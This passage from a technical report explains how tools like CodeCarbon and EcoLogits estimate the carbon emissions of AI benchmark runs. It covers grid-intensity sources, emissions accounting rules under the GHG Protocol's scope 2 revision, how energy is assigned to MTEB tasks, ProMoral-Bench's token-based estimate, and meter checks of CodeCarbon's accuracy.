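| 2 | CodeCarbon's file of cloud regions | The run is on a cloud provider and region in the file |
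| 3 | Live data from Electricity Maps, a grid-data service | The user has entered an access token |
| 4 | Regional data | The machine is in a known region of the US, Canada, China, Sweden, Norway or Finland |
| 5 | Country data | The country is in CodeCarbon's file |
| 6 | The world average, 475 g/kWh | Nothing else has worked |

The cloud file helps mostly with Google's data centres, because Google publishes a carbon intensity for each region while Amazon and Microsoft don't. On a machine rented from Amazon, CodeCarbon normally prints a warning and looks up the machine's location instead. If it can't find the location or doesn't recognise the country code, it uses 475 g/kWh.

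The emissions.csv file doesn't record where CodeCarbon got its carbon intensity value, so a row based on a live reading for the right grid looks the same as one based on the world average. CodeCarbon's maintainers advise checking the warnings printed at the start of a run, or entering a value by hand to be certain.

A reader who has only the file can divide the logged emissions by the logged energy to find the carbon intensity CodeCarbon used, but not its source. The PUE setting doesn't affect the result, because it raises both by the same factor. A result of 0.475 kg/kWh almost certainly means that CodeCarbon fell back on the world average. A result of 0.350 kg/kWh matches the US national value, but it could also come from a live reading of another grid.

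CodeCarbon's methodology page lists only Our World in Data, a site that compiles public statistics, as a source of country data, but the FAQ also lists electricity mixes from globalpetrolprices.com. The FAQ entry may be left over from an earlier version, and a log from that time could contain a different value for the same country.

### Different sources count different things

Even when CodeCarbon finds a local value, its meaning depends on the place.

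| Place | Origin of the value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Ember, an energy think tank, through Our World in Data | All greenhouse gases over the life cycle |
| US states | eGRID2023, from the Environmental Protection Agency | Greenhouse gases from power plants, per kWh generated |
| Chinese provinces | Official factors for 2023 | CO2 alone, from power plants |

The carbon intensity values for US states range from 24 g/kWh in Vermont to 893 g/kWh in West Virginia, and those for China range from 133 g/kWh in Yunnan to 680 g/kWh in Tianjin. The emissions estimates for a run in Tianjin and a run in Poland cover different gases and different stages of the fuel's life cycle, though both appear in the log as CO2e.

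The mismatch can affect even a single machine in China. CodeCarbon uses a CO2-only figure if it identifies the machine's province, but the national lifecycle figure of 525 g/kWh if it identifies only the country. Tibet always gets the national figure because the official provincial table leaves it out.

Another limitation of eGRID output rates is that they cover only power plants inside a state, while computers there may also use imported electricity. Vermont imports much of its electricity from Canada and from the rest of New England, where gas plants generate a large share, so 24 g/kWh is probably too low for a computer in Vermont.

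These differences in definition are small compared with the differences between grids. In the hypothetical gas example, leaving out methane leaks lowered the factor by 18%. A difference that size would hardly affect a comparison between Vermont and West Virginia, but it could reverse the order of two runs on grids with similar carbon intensities.

### One run at four intensities

The Singapore run's 0.735 kWh would give these results at other carbon intensities:

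| Value applied | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 24 g/kWh | 18 g |
| US national value | 350 g/kWh | 257 g |
| World average | 475 g/kWh | 349 g |
| West Virginia | 893 g/kWh | 656 g |

If CodeCarbon can't locate a machine, it uses the world average carbon intensity. The logged emissions would then be about 20 times the state figure in Vermont and just over half the state figure in West Virginia. The world average therefore can't be treated as an upper or lower bound, and a log that uses it contains no information about the local grid.

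Published values for the same place also differ. In an essay published by SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, Google engineer David Patterson puts West Virginia at 840 g/kWh, 6% below CodeCarbon's figure. He gives about 760 g/kWh for Bełchatów in Poland and 10 for Oslo. The ratio is about 76 to 1, roughly twice that between West Virginia and Vermont.

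### Annual and hourly factors

Most of CodeCarbon's carbon intensity values are annual averages. A grid's carbon intensity changes by the hour as the sun sets, the wind drops and evening demand rises, and an hourly factor reflects those changes.

In a hypothetical sunny region, the carbon intensity is 150 g/kWh for six hours around midday and 450 g/kWh for the other eighteen. If electricity use is steady, the annual average is 375 g/kWh. The estimate for the 0.735 kWh run is 276 g with the annual average, but with hourly factors it is 110 g at noon and 331 g at midnight.

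The annual factor gives about the right total for a server that is busy all year. For an evaluation run that lasts an hour or two, it can be far too high or too low, because carbon intensity varies with the time of day. CodeCarbon accounts for this variation only if the user opts in to live data from Electricity Maps.

A more detailed emission factor isn't always more accurate, however. In a consultation on the rules for corporate reporting, companies and researchers raised the concern that the most granular factor may not suit every location or pattern of use, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). For instance, an hourly estimate for the wrong region could be less accurate than an annual figure for the right one.

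### Average and marginal factors

An average emission factor is a grid's total emissions divided by its total electricity. A marginal factor is the estimated increase in emissions from using one more kilowatt-hour. The two can differ widely because the extra electricity comes from whichever plant increases its output, and that plant may emit much more or less per kilowatt-hour than the grid average.

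A hypothetical grid gets 80% of its electricity from hydroelectric dams at 26 g/kWh and 20% from gas at 490 g/kWh, so its average factor is 119 g/kWh. If the dams are already at full output, any extra electricity comes from gas, so the marginal factor is 490 g/kWh. The estimated emissions of the 0.735 kWh run are then 87 g by the average method and 360 g by the marginal one.

The marginal factor can also be the lower one. On a windy night, a grid operator may switch off turbines because nobody needs the electricity. A computer that starts up then could run on wind power that would otherwise be wasted, even on a grid that gets much of its electricity from coal.

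Accountants call the average approach attributional because it divides existing emissions among users, and the marginal approach consequential because it estimates the consequences of a decision. CodeCarbon uses averages, so its figure is a run's share of the grid's emissions, not the amount that cancelling the run would have avoided.

The same caution applies to moving a run to a cleaner hour. On the sunny grid above, waiting from midnight until noon cuts the emissions estimate based on hourly average intensity by two-thirds. But if a gas plant supplies the extra electricity at both times, the delay does not reduce emissions. Some respondents to the consultation argued that shifting electricity use to cleaner periods reduces emissions and that reports should reflect this, while others doubted that it achieves much.

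Marginal factors would answer the question more directly, but they are harder to establish. They depend on what each plant would have generated without the extra demand, which has to be modelled because meters record only actual generation. Over a few hours, extra demand changes how existing plants run (the operating margin). Over years, it also affects which plants companies build (the build margin). How to weight the two is among the open questions in a slide presentation by GHG Protocol. The operating margin seems more relevant to a single benchmark run, which is too small to affect what companies build. The build margin becomes important when many thousands of runs add up to lasting demand for new data centres.

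### Location-based and market-based accounting

Another question is whether a company's contracts to buy clean electricity should lower the emissions it reports. The main rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a standards body set up by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It calls emissions from purchased electricity, heat, steam and cooling "scope 2" emissions. Since 2015, its guidance has required companies with contracts for particular sources of electricity to report their scope 2 emissions in two ways.

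- The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grids where the company operates.
- The market-based method uses the intensity of the electricity the company has chosen to buy.

The market-based method depends on energy attribute certificates. A renewable plant receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. A company can buy the certificate bundled with the electricity, often under a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm. It can also buy an unbundled certificate, which lets it claim the clean generation while getting its electricity elsewhere.

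Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid with an intensity of 400 g/kWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it buys 100,000 solar certificates, its market-based emissions can fall to zero, though the same power stations still supply it. To stop two companies claiming the same clean electricity, everyone without certificates should use the "residual mix", the average intensity of the electricity nobody has claimed. Many places have no published residual mix, and the 2015 guidance then lets companies use the ordinary grid average, which still includes electricity that others have claimed.

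Patterson objects mainly to the loose match between certificates and consumption. A company may buy certificates from far away on the same continent and apply them to electricity it used at any time that year, so solar power from a June afternoon can cover a data centre's use on a December night. He adds that unbundled certificates are cheap and unlikely to add clean power beyond what developers had already planned.

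He favours hourly matching, which Google calls 24/7 carbon-free energy. A purchase counts only if the clean electricity reaches the same local grid in the same hour as the company uses it. Any shortfall in an hour counts as ordinary grid electricity, and a surplus at noon can't make up for it. His figures for Google in 2023 show how much the rules matter:

| Method | Google's factor for 2023 | The 0.735 kWh run |
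|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 g/kWh | 269 g |
| Hourly and local matching | 212 g/kWh | 156 g |
| Market-based, under current rules | 135 g/kWh | 99 g |

All the factors describe the same electricity in the same year. Compared with the location-based figure, the market-based figure is 231 g/kWh lower under current rules and 154 g/kWh lower with hourly matching. So about two-thirds of Google's reduction remains under hourly matching, and the rest comes from clean electricity generated at times or in places that don't match Google's electricity use.

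Other companies might keep less of their reduction than Google does. According to Patterson's table, which draws on company reports and the *Financial Times*, Google bought no unbundled certificates in 2023, while they amounted to 58% of total energy for Amazon and 53% for Microsoft. Amazon reported 15.7 million tonnes of location-based emissions and 2.8 million market-based; Microsoft reported 8.1 million and 0.4 million. Microsoft has since said it will stop buying unbundled certificates. Patterson works for Google, which has promoted hourly matching for years and looks better than its rivals under it. But by his figures, Google's own emissions factor also rises by more than half when the stricter rule replaces the current one.

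Hourly matching is easy to confuse with hourly grid factors. An hourly grid factor measures how clean the grid was when a computer ran, regardless of who bought which electricity. Hourly matching is a rule for which electricity purchases a company may count. Google's figure of 212 g/kWh uses hourly matching, so it reflects Google's purchases.

CodeCarbon's grid averages broadly follow the location-based method, but a user can enter a market-based figure by hand, and the log would not distinguish between the two. Someone running a benchmark in a Google data centre could enter 135 instead of 366 and report 63% lower emissions for the same work.

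### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules

The GHG Protocol began revising its scope 2 guidance in 2022. A group of about 45 experts spent two years on proposals, and the organisation put them out for public comment from October 2025 to January 2026.

The draft kept both methods but made their rules stricter. For market-based figures, large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and the clean electricity would have to come from a place that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching. Where no residual mix exists, companies would have to treat unmatched electricity as coming from fossil fuels. For location-based figures, companies would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public and from a credible source.

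Nearly 1,100 responses arrived from 56 countries. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the 909 ratings of the hourly matching proposal:

| Respondents | In favour | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 70% |
| Companies | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26% | 62% |
| Academics and researchers | 48% | 45% |
| Non-profit organisations | 49% | 45% |
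| Data and software providers | 81% | 19% |

Among supporters of hourly matching, 96% said that it better reflects how grids work and prevents claims of "solar at night". Among opponents, 87% feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, and 86% objected to the administrative work and cost. Some respondents also objected that nobody can trace electricity through a shared grid at any time scale, so finer matching adds detail but does not make the link between a buyer and a power station any more physical. Some of them wanted consequential accounting to supplement or replace the market-based figure.

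The 22% figure is weak evidence about whether hourly matching is sound, because nearly half of those who rated it were companies, which would bear the cost. The 21 data and software providers supported it most, but they might sell the tools that companies would need. Academics, who had less money at stake, were almost evenly divided.

The organisation's board didn't adopt the draft. In July 2026 it asked the expert group to work on several market-based approaches, reflecting different views of how buying clean electricity reduces emissions. On 29 July GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization's equivalent. The plan includes separate statements for a company's physical emissions, its market-based emissions, and the effects of its actions, estimated by consequential methods. In its answers to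 questions about the announcement, GHG Protocol (2026) schedules a new consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028.

Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported that the expert group would meet again in September to seek a compromise, and that consequential reporting was back under discussion. In October, *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight* (Worland, 2026) still described passionate infighting over the rules. The GHG Protocol had not announced a final choice by early December.

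Others are moving towards hourly data without waiting. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis. But Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the initiative will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks its clean energy with certificates that record the hour of generation, as Stauffer (2026) describes in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

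The GHG Protocol's rules apply to companies' annual accounts and do not bind benchmark developers. However, they affect the figures that cloud companies publish, which may be the only ones available to a researcher who rents a machine. Until the new standard appears, a cloud company can still report market-based emissions close to zero for a data centre that runs on gas-fired electricity every night.

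## Assigning emissions to a single benchmark task

A grid factor converts electricity use into a mass of CO2e, but estimating one task's emissions first requires deciding which electricity use belongs to that task. During an evaluation, a computer may download data, load a model, encode texts, compute scores and run another user's program. CodeCarbon estimates the electricity one computer uses between a start command and a stop command, so the result depends on where the benchmark's code places those commands and what else the computer does between them.

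### MTEB's tracker setting

CO2 logging in MTEB is optional. MTEB's *Running the Evaluation* tells users to install MTEB with its CodeCarbon add-on and set `co2_tracker=True` in the command that starts an evaluation. If they omit the setting, MTEB still tracks emissions on any computer that has CodeCarbon, according to the command's reference page, *Evaluation*.

In January 2026, however, the code printed on the same page ignored the user's `co2_tracker` setting by default. It passed `co2_tracker=False` to the function that runs the task unless the user set `raise_error=False`. The `raise_error` setting, which was on by default, stopped the evaluation with an error message if a task failed. Anyone who copied the page's example of CO2 tracking would have received scores but no emissions estimate. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, had already described the code base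 as "more prone to code-documentation inconsistencies" as it grew.

This fault doesn't explain gaps in older results, because the command became the recommended way to run MTEB with version 2, which Hugging Face announced in October 2025 (*Introducing MTEB v2*). Enevoldsen and colleagues had published their results, with emissions, earlier that year. They don't say how many of the stored results include an emissions value. Anyone adding up emissions across the repository should count those results first, because a missing value means that nobody tracked the run's emissions, not that they were zero.

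### What the tracked interval contains

MTEB's guide divides an evaluation into downloading the dataset, encoding the samples and scoring the output. Loading the model comes before encoding and scoring, and its emissions need to be recorded separately.

The tracked interval excludes model loading, because the code loads the model before calling the function that receives the tracker setting. If a user supplies a list of tasks and a model's description instead of a loaded model, the code reloads the model for every task it has to run, and the tracker counts none of those loads. This matters little for a long task but can matter for a short one. On a server that draws 150 W when idle and 650 W while encoding (invented figures, reused in the cases below), one minute of loading at 150 W uses 2.5 Wh, while a task that encodes its texts in four seconds uses 0.7 Wh.

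The tracked interval probably includes downloading the dataset and scoring, as well as encoding. The function that receives the tracker setting also receives the number of processes for loading data, so it appears to handle the whole task, from loading the dataset to scoring. If the dataset is already on disk, the emissions estimate would be lower.

Enevoldsen and colleagues don't list energy or carbon intensity among the contents of a stored result, which limits what a reader can learn from the emissions value. For example, a running time of 600 seconds and emissions of 0.05 kg would work out to 300 g per hour. A machine drawing 350 W on a grid at 857 g/kWh would emit at that rate, but so would one drawing 700 W at 429 g/kWh. A reader couldn't tell which combination produced the result, but could rule out a computer with one GPU on Vermont's grid, because at 24 g/kWh it would have to draw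 12.5 kW, far more than such a computer uses.

The value also describes a particular run more than a model. Chung and colleagues designed MTEB so that anyone who repeats an evaluation with the same versions gets identical scores on a different machine, but emissions change with the hardware, the grid and settings such as the batch size, which is the number of texts the model encodes at once. MTEB's default batch size is 32, which may leave a large GPU partly idle. Its guide also suggests loading the model at lower numerical precision to speed up encoding. Community members submit many of the leaderboard's results, and they run the evaluations on different computers.

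### A GPU shared with another job

CodeCarbon always measures the whole GPU, so if two people share one and both track their work, they count its electricity twice. It is hard to divide the electricity fairly between them. Suppose a GPU draws 80 W when idle, 400 W with only job A running, 300 W with only job B, and 550 W with both. If both jobs run together for an hour, the GPU uses 550 Wh.

| Rule | Job A | Job B | Sum |
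|---|---|---|---|
| Each job gets the whole reading | 550 Wh | 550 Wh | 1,100 Wh |
| Each job gets what it adds to the other | 250 Wh | 150 Wh | 400 Wh |
| Average over both orders of arrival | 325 Wh | 225 Wh | 550 Wh |

CodeCarbon's figures follow the first rule and add up to double the actual energy use. The second rule assigns each job the energy that would have been saved by not running it. This is useful for deciding whether to cancel a job, but it leaves 150 Wh unassigned.

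The third rule is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared total. Job A adds 320 W if it starts on an idle GPU and 250 W if job B is already running, an average of 285 W. Job B adds 220 W if it starts first and 150 W if it starts second, an average of 185 W. Adding half of the 80 W of idle power to each average gives 325 W and 225 W, which add up to the meter's total.

The third rule is the best for a published figure, but it requires measuring each job alone. Sharing a GPU can also make both jobs run longer and change their power draw. Reserving a GPU for the evaluation is much simpler.

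Emissions are easier to assign when the jobs on a shared machine run on separate GPUs. Programs often use the environment variable CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES to choose which NVIDIA GPUs they run on. According to CodeCarbon's *API Reference*, the library reads the same variable and tracks only those GPUs. Without it, the estimate for an evaluation on one GPU of an eight-GPU server could include electricity used by jobs on the other seven. The variable doesn't divide the processor or memory, so in CodeCarbon's default mode the figures for those still cover the whole machine.

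### Power the machine would have drawn anyway

A hypothetical server draws 150 W when idle and 650 W while encoding. There are at least three defensible figures for the emissions to assign to an hour-long run.

The server used 650 Wh during the one-hour run, which is the figure CodeCarbon tries to estimate. It would have used 150 Wh sitting idle, so the run added 500 Wh. If the server works six hours a day and sits idle for the other eighteen, it uses 2,700 Wh a day while idle. Spreading this over the six working hours adds 450 Wh to each, which brings the run's total to 1,100 Wh.

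The first figure is useful for deciding whether to run one more evaluation on a server that stays on regardless. The last is useful for an institution that wants the figures for its tasks to add up to its electricity bill, but it also rises when other people use the server less, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

Including or excluding idle power can change a comparison between models. Suppose a small model raises the server's power to 250 W and also runs for an hour. The large model uses 2.6 times as much energy with idle power included (650 against 250 Wh) and 5 times as much without it (500 against 100 Wh).

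For a benchmark, the middle figure is a reasonable default because it requires no assumption about how the server is used outside the run. Readers could calculate the first figure if evaluators published the server's idle wattage. CodeCarbon's log doesn't include it, but evaluators can measure it by tracking the idle machine for a few minutes before the run.

### Embeddings an earlier task has already paid for

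Flores contains the same sentences in many languages, and MTEB uses it to test whether a model can match each sentence with its translation. The English sentences in the English–Hindi pair are the same as those in the English–Bosnian pair, so a program that saves its embeddings has to encode them only once. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that saving embeddings cut the number of English documents to encode from 410,000 to 1,012.

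If a benchmark tests every pair among n languages and encodes both sides of each pair separately, it encodes n(n − 1) sets of sentences. If it saves and reuses the embeddings, it encodes only n sets. For 100 languages, that is 9,900 sets without reuse and 100 with it.

Reusing the encoded English sentences saves energy, but the energy recorded for each language pair then depends on which pair runs first. If each language takes 10 Wh to encode and English–Hindi runs first, it uses 20 Wh and English–Bosnian uses 10 Wh. In the reverse order, the figures swap, but the total is still 30 Wh. Splitting the 10 Wh for the English sentences equally gives each pair 15 Wh, but both figures change if someone adds a third pair.

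The same thing happens between tasks if a user keeps the embeddings of documents that two tasks share. For comparing tasks, it is cleanest to empty the cache before each one, although this uses more electricity. For measuring the emissions of a whole benchmark, the cache should stay on, but then only the total is of much use.

MTEB also caches finished results and returns them without running the model again. Users can fill the cache with public results from the online repository, so a table of results may include emissions from other people's computers, in other countries and years. The sum of these emissions estimates the total from producing the table, but a user who only downloaded the results caused almost none of it.

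### A slow download

MrTidyRetrieval, one of MTEB's larger datasets, is about 15 GB. MTEB reports that downloading it took around 40 minutes, or 30 with a faster tool.

On the imaginary server, waiting 40 minutes for the data to download at 150 W uses 100 Wh. If a small model then encodes and scores the data in five minutes at 650 W, that uses another 54 Wh. CodeCarbon would record 154 Wh for the first run but only 54 Wh for a second run with the data already on the disk. Almost two-thirds of the first figure would come from the slow connection and would be the same for any model.

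Downloading a dataset uses electricity, so an institution should include it in its total emissions. That electricity shouldn't count towards the emissions reported for a model, though. Downloading every dataset before the tracked run starts keeps it out of the model's figure.

### Failed runs and repeats

MTEB does not keep emissions estimates for failed tasks. In the January 2026 code, the tracker works only with `raise_error=False`. With that setting, a failed task returns an error and no result, so there is no entry to hold an estimate. If a task crashes twice 90% of the way through and succeeds on the third attempt, it uses about 2.8 times the energy of a single run, but the stored estimate covers only the third attempt.

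When a task already has partial results, MTEB by default runs only the missing parts, such as a test split or a language, and merges the new results with the stored ones. The emissions value then covers the full task only if CodeCarbon tracked both runs and the merge added the two estimates.

Reproducing a benchmark score takes the energy of one clean run, but obtaining it originally can take much more, because every attempt uses energy. A benchmark that stores only the clean run's energy shouldn't present it as the total used to obtain the score. ProMoral-Bench, discussed below, adds 50% to its logged total to account for failures.

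### A run on several machines

If a large model needs two servers and only one runs a tracker, the log can miss half the electricity. Starting a tracker in every process overcounts it. If four processes on one server each run a tracker in the default mode, each tracker will log the whole server's electricity use.

When a task runs on several machines, each machine needs its own tracker. Emissions should be calculated for each machine and then added, because the machines may be on different grids. Two servers that use 2 kWh each, one in Vermont and one in West Virginia, emit 48 g and 1,786 g by CodeCarbon's factors, or 1.83 kg together. Applying Vermont's factor to all 4 kWh would give 96 g.

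### Models behind an API

Many models run only on their provider's computers, so a benchmark sends each question or text through an application programming interface (API) and receives the output. MTEB's *Overview* gives OpenAI's embedding API as an example of a model users can test this way.

A tracker on the user's computer can't measure the energy used by the provider's hardware. If an API takes ten minutes to encode a dataset, a laptop drawing 20 W uses 3.3 Wh in that time, which emits 1.6 g of CO2e at the world average of 475 g/kWh. The imaginary server, running a model locally for the same ten minutes, uses 108 Wh and emits 51 g. The model behind the API may be many times larger, yet its entry shows about a thirtieth of the emissions.

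The laptop's figure depends on the time spent waiting for responses. If the provider limits how many requests a customer can send per minute, the evaluation takes longer and the logged emissions rise, even though the model does no extra computation. Sending ten requests at once shortens the evaluation and lowers the logged emissions. A local estimate for an API model should therefore never appear in the same column as one for a model that ran on the tracked machine, and leaving the cell empty would be more informative.

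Chung and colleagues note that users who report results from an API have to trust the provider to keep serving the same version of the model. Estimating emissions requires more trust, because the user doesn't know the chip type, the data centre's location or how many other customers' requests the chip was handling. The provider faces the shared-GPU problem on a much larger scale, and only the provider has the readings to solve it.

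### ProMoral-Bench's estimate from tokens

Users do know how many tokens they sent and received, because providers charge for them. Multiplying that number by an assumed energy per token gives a rough estimate:

energy (J) = tokens × energy per token (J)

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ProMoral-Bench*, a benchmark of moral judgement and resistance to harmful requests. They tested ten ways of prompting GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all through APIs. Their calculation has five steps.

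1. The logs show 96.6 million tokens. Multiplying by 1.5 to cover preliminary tuning, retries and answers that the scoring code couldn't read gives about 145 million.
2. At an assumed 2.5 J per token, that is 362.5 million joules.
3. Dividing by 3.6 million joules per kWh gives about 100 kWh.
4. A PUE of 1.15, for cooling and other data-centre overhead, raises this to 115 kWh.
5. An assumed carbon intensity of 0.35 to 0.45 kg/kWh gives 40 to 52 kg of CO2e, which the paper reports as 40 to 55 kg.

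Without the PUE step, the result would be 35 to 45 kg.

Only the count of 96.6 million tokens comes from logs, and the paper's other tables support it. They list the number of evaluations for each prompting strategy and an estimated energy per query. Multiplying the two and summing over the ten strategies gives about 76 kWh, close to the 77 kWh calculated from the logged tokens alone at 2.5 J each with the same PUE. The factor of 1.5 adds the remaining 38 kWh or so. The paper gives reasons for this factor but no count of retries or failures.

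Like the total, the energy per query is calculated, not measured. The paper's energy table simply converts token counts to watt-hours. For example, the "Thought Experiment" strategy takes a model through five stages of questions, answers and summaries before it decides, and uses 12,487 tokens on average. At 2.5 J per token and a PUE of 1.15, that is 9.97 Wh, exactly the figure in the table.

It is still useful for seeing where the tokens went:

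| Strategy | Evaluations | Energy per query | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Shot (a direct question) | 14,366 | 0.37 Wh | 5.3 kWh |
| Few-Shot (five worked examples first) | 13,777 | 0.98 Wh | 13.5 kWh |
| Self-Correct | 2,370 | 4.60 Wh | 10.9 kWh |
| Thought Experiment | 1,399 | 9.97 Wh | 13.9 kWh |

Thomas and colleagues used smaller samples for Self-Correct and Thought Experiment to save money. The two methods then made up 5% of the evaluations but still used about a third of the estimated energy. On the same number of questions, Thought Experiment would use 27 times as much energy as Zero-Shot.

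The estimate can't be divided among the four models in the same way. The providers don't all publish the sizes of their models, so the estimate uses a single rate that blends different designs. Applying that rate to each model would only rank them by tokens processed. Claude Sonnet 4 would probably show lower emissions because it answered only 12,920 items, compared with roughly 21,600 for each of the others.

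A tracker on the researchers' own computer would have reported much lower emissions than the token method. The paper estimates the average wait for each strategy, from 4.1 seconds for Zero-Shot to 88.2 for Thought Experiment. Run one after another, all 77,653 evaluations would take about 201 hours. A 20 W laptop would use 4 kWh in that time and emit 1.6 kg at 0.4 kg/kWh. The token method gives 31 kg for the same queries on the same basis. Sending ten requests at a time would reduce the laptop's figure to 0.16 kg without changing the provider's.

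### How many joules per token?

The 2.5 J figure is the weakest number in the calculation. Thomas and colleagues call it a standard estimate for frontier models, and the calculation's result is proportional to it.

The measured timings in *Don't Pass@k* allow a rough check. Its models used 139.6 GPU-seconds for about 15,400 tokens, an average of 0.0091 GPU-seconds per token. If the GPUs drew between 350 and 700 W, each token took 3.2 to 6.3 J. This power range is an assumption, and the result excludes the rest of the server. The next table applies these values, and two lower ones, to ProMoral-Bench's 145 million tokens.

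| Energy per token | Energy, with a PUE of 1.15 | Emissions at 0.35 to 0.45 kg/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 J | 23 kWh | 8 to 10 kg |
| 1 J | 46 kWh | 16 to 21 kg |
| 2.5 J (ProMoral-Bench) | 115 kWh | 40 to 52 kg |
| 3.2 J | 148 kWh | 52 to 67 kg |
| 6.3 J | 292 kWh | 102 to 131 kg |

The published range of 40 to 55 kg accounts for uncertainty about the grid but not about the energy per token. A range of roughly 10 to 130 kg would better reflect the uncertainty, though the true figure could fall outside it. A commercial provider can lower the energy per token by processing many customers' requests together on one GPU, while a very large model uses more energy per token.

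A single rate also assigns the same energy to input and output tokens. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together but generates its answer one token at a time, so an output token usually takes much more energy than an input token. If an input token takes 0.3 J and an output token 5 J, the average is 0.77 J per token when 90% of the tokens are input and 2.65 J when half are. Few-Shot prompts add five examples to the input, so a flat rate probably overstates their energy use compared with strategies that make the model write at length. Publishing input and output token counts separately for each model and task would let readers redo the calculation when better rates appear.

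### EcoLogits

EcoLogits automates this kind of estimate for models used through an API. mlco2, the open-source project behind both CodeCarbon and EcoLogits, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google among the providers EcoLogits covers. The tool works alongside the provider's Python library and adds to each response an estimate of the energy used in kilowatt-hours and the emissions in kilograms of CO2e.

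It calculates these from information about the request, including the model's name, the number of tokens and the response time. This improves on ProMoral-Bench's method in one respect, by allowing the energy per token to differ between models. However, it still relies on a model of the provider's hardware rather than measurements from it. The size of a commercial system must also be assumed if it is undisclosed.

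Emissions are easier to assign to a task with EcoLogits than with CodeCarbon. EcoLogits attaches an estimate to each response, and each response answers a known question, so adding up the estimates gives a total for the task. That total excludes idle time, slow downloads and other users' programs on the local machine. A response that the scoring code can't read still has an estimate, and a careful evaluator would include it in the total. Including these responses would replace part of ProMoral-Bench's 1.5 with a count.

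The two tools cover different computers, so a user can add CodeCarbon's figure for the laptop to EcoLogits' figure for the provider without double counting. The sum still mixes different kinds of estimate, because EcoLogits uses life-cycle models, which can include more than the electricity that CodeCarbon counts. A benchmark that tests both open models and API models should store the local and remote estimates in separate fields, each with the name and version of the tool that produced it.

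## How the estimates compare with metered electricity

Only the provider could check an EcoLogits estimate against a meter. When a model runs on a local computer, anyone can check CodeCarbon's estimate by plugging the computer into a meter and running a task with the tracker on. Fischer did this with 50 models in 2025.

### Fifty models on one workstation

Fischer used a desktop workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming card. A camera photographed the plug-in meter, and a program read the digits from the pictures.

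Thirty of the models were image classifiers, which each labelled photographs for two minutes. The other 20 were language models, which each answered prompts for 15 minutes. They ranged from about 2 million to 23 billion parameters. Fischer averaged the results over three runs.

On the GPU, CodeCarbon 3.0.1 underestimated electricity use for every model, generally by 20 to 30%. Its power estimates often differed from the meter's readings by more than 100 W. The error of "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract covers CodeCarbon and static estimates together.

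The static estimates were based on an assumed draw of 300 W for every GPU run. They ranged from about 40% too low for the largest models to 40% too high for the smallest. The language model Magistral had the highest average metered draw, 534 W, which makes the 300 W assumption 44% too low. For a model that draws 214 W, the assumption is 40% too high.

The error range of −40% to +40% depends on the wattage Fischer entered. With 450 W instead of 300 W, the error would be −16% for Magistral and +110% for the 214 W model. A static estimate can come very close to the metered value, but only when the assumed wattage is close to the model's actual power draw. For the small classifiers, the static estimates had smaller errors than CodeCarbon. CodeCarbon did better on the large models because its estimate rose with their power draw.

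The meter has errors too. A two-minute run at 300 W uses only 10 Wh, so if the display moved in steps of 1 Wh, rounding could shift a single result by up to 10%. Fischer doesn't give the step size or the meter's accuracy. But rounding can't explain the main finding, because it would push some results up and others down. It matters much less for the language models, which ran for 15 minutes and used far more electricity per run.

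### Larger errors without the GPU

Fischer also ran the image classifiers on the processor alone. For nearly all of them, the errors were more than ten times as large as on the GPU. In the most extreme case, EfficientNetV2S, CodeCarbon missed 5,225 joules per 1,000 images on the processor and 12 on the GPU.

These errors are in joules, and a processor takes much longer than a GPU to classify the same images. For example, a computer might need one second to classify 1,000 images with its GPU and 50 seconds without it. If CodeCarbon misses 100 W in both cases, it misses 100 joules with the GPU and 5,000 without it, even if both estimates are 25% too low. Fischer's comparison shows that CodeCarbon misses more energy per image in processor-only runs, but not how the percentage errors compare.

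Fischer also doesn't report whether CodeCarbon read the processor's energy counter or estimated its power from load. On a processor-only run, the method could matter more than anything else in the setup.

The same caution applies to Fischer's results on settings. Classifying 16 images at a time instead of 4 reduced both the energy per image and the error, but a smaller total would be expected to have a smaller error in joules.

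### The correction factor for Fischer's workstation

If an estimate is too low by a fraction u of the metered energy, the correction is:

metered energy = logged energy ÷ (1 − u)

To correct a 20% underestimate, the logged figure is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and for 30%, by 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43. A task that CodeCarbon logs at 1 kWh on Fischer's workstation therefore probably used between 1.25 and 1.43 kWh at the wall. Adding 20 to 30% to the logged figure would give too low a result, because Fischer's percentages are shares of the larger, metered figure.

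The electricity missing from CodeCarbon's estimates goes to parts that the tool doesn't count, such as the power supply. Some of this use grows with the load. A power supply that is 90% efficient draws about 111 W for every 100 W it delivers, so it wastes 22 W when it delivers 200 W and 56 W when it delivers 500 W.

Fischer suggests that tools like CodeCarbon could build in constant factors to correct their errors. This might work for one workstation under steady load, but a single factor doesn't hold even on one machine if the load changes. CodeCarbon's maintainers compared the processor reading on their Threadripper desktop with a plug meter at two loads:

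| Load | Processor reading | Plug meter | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 40 W | 100 W | 2.5 |
| 100% | 171 W | 280 W | 1.6 |

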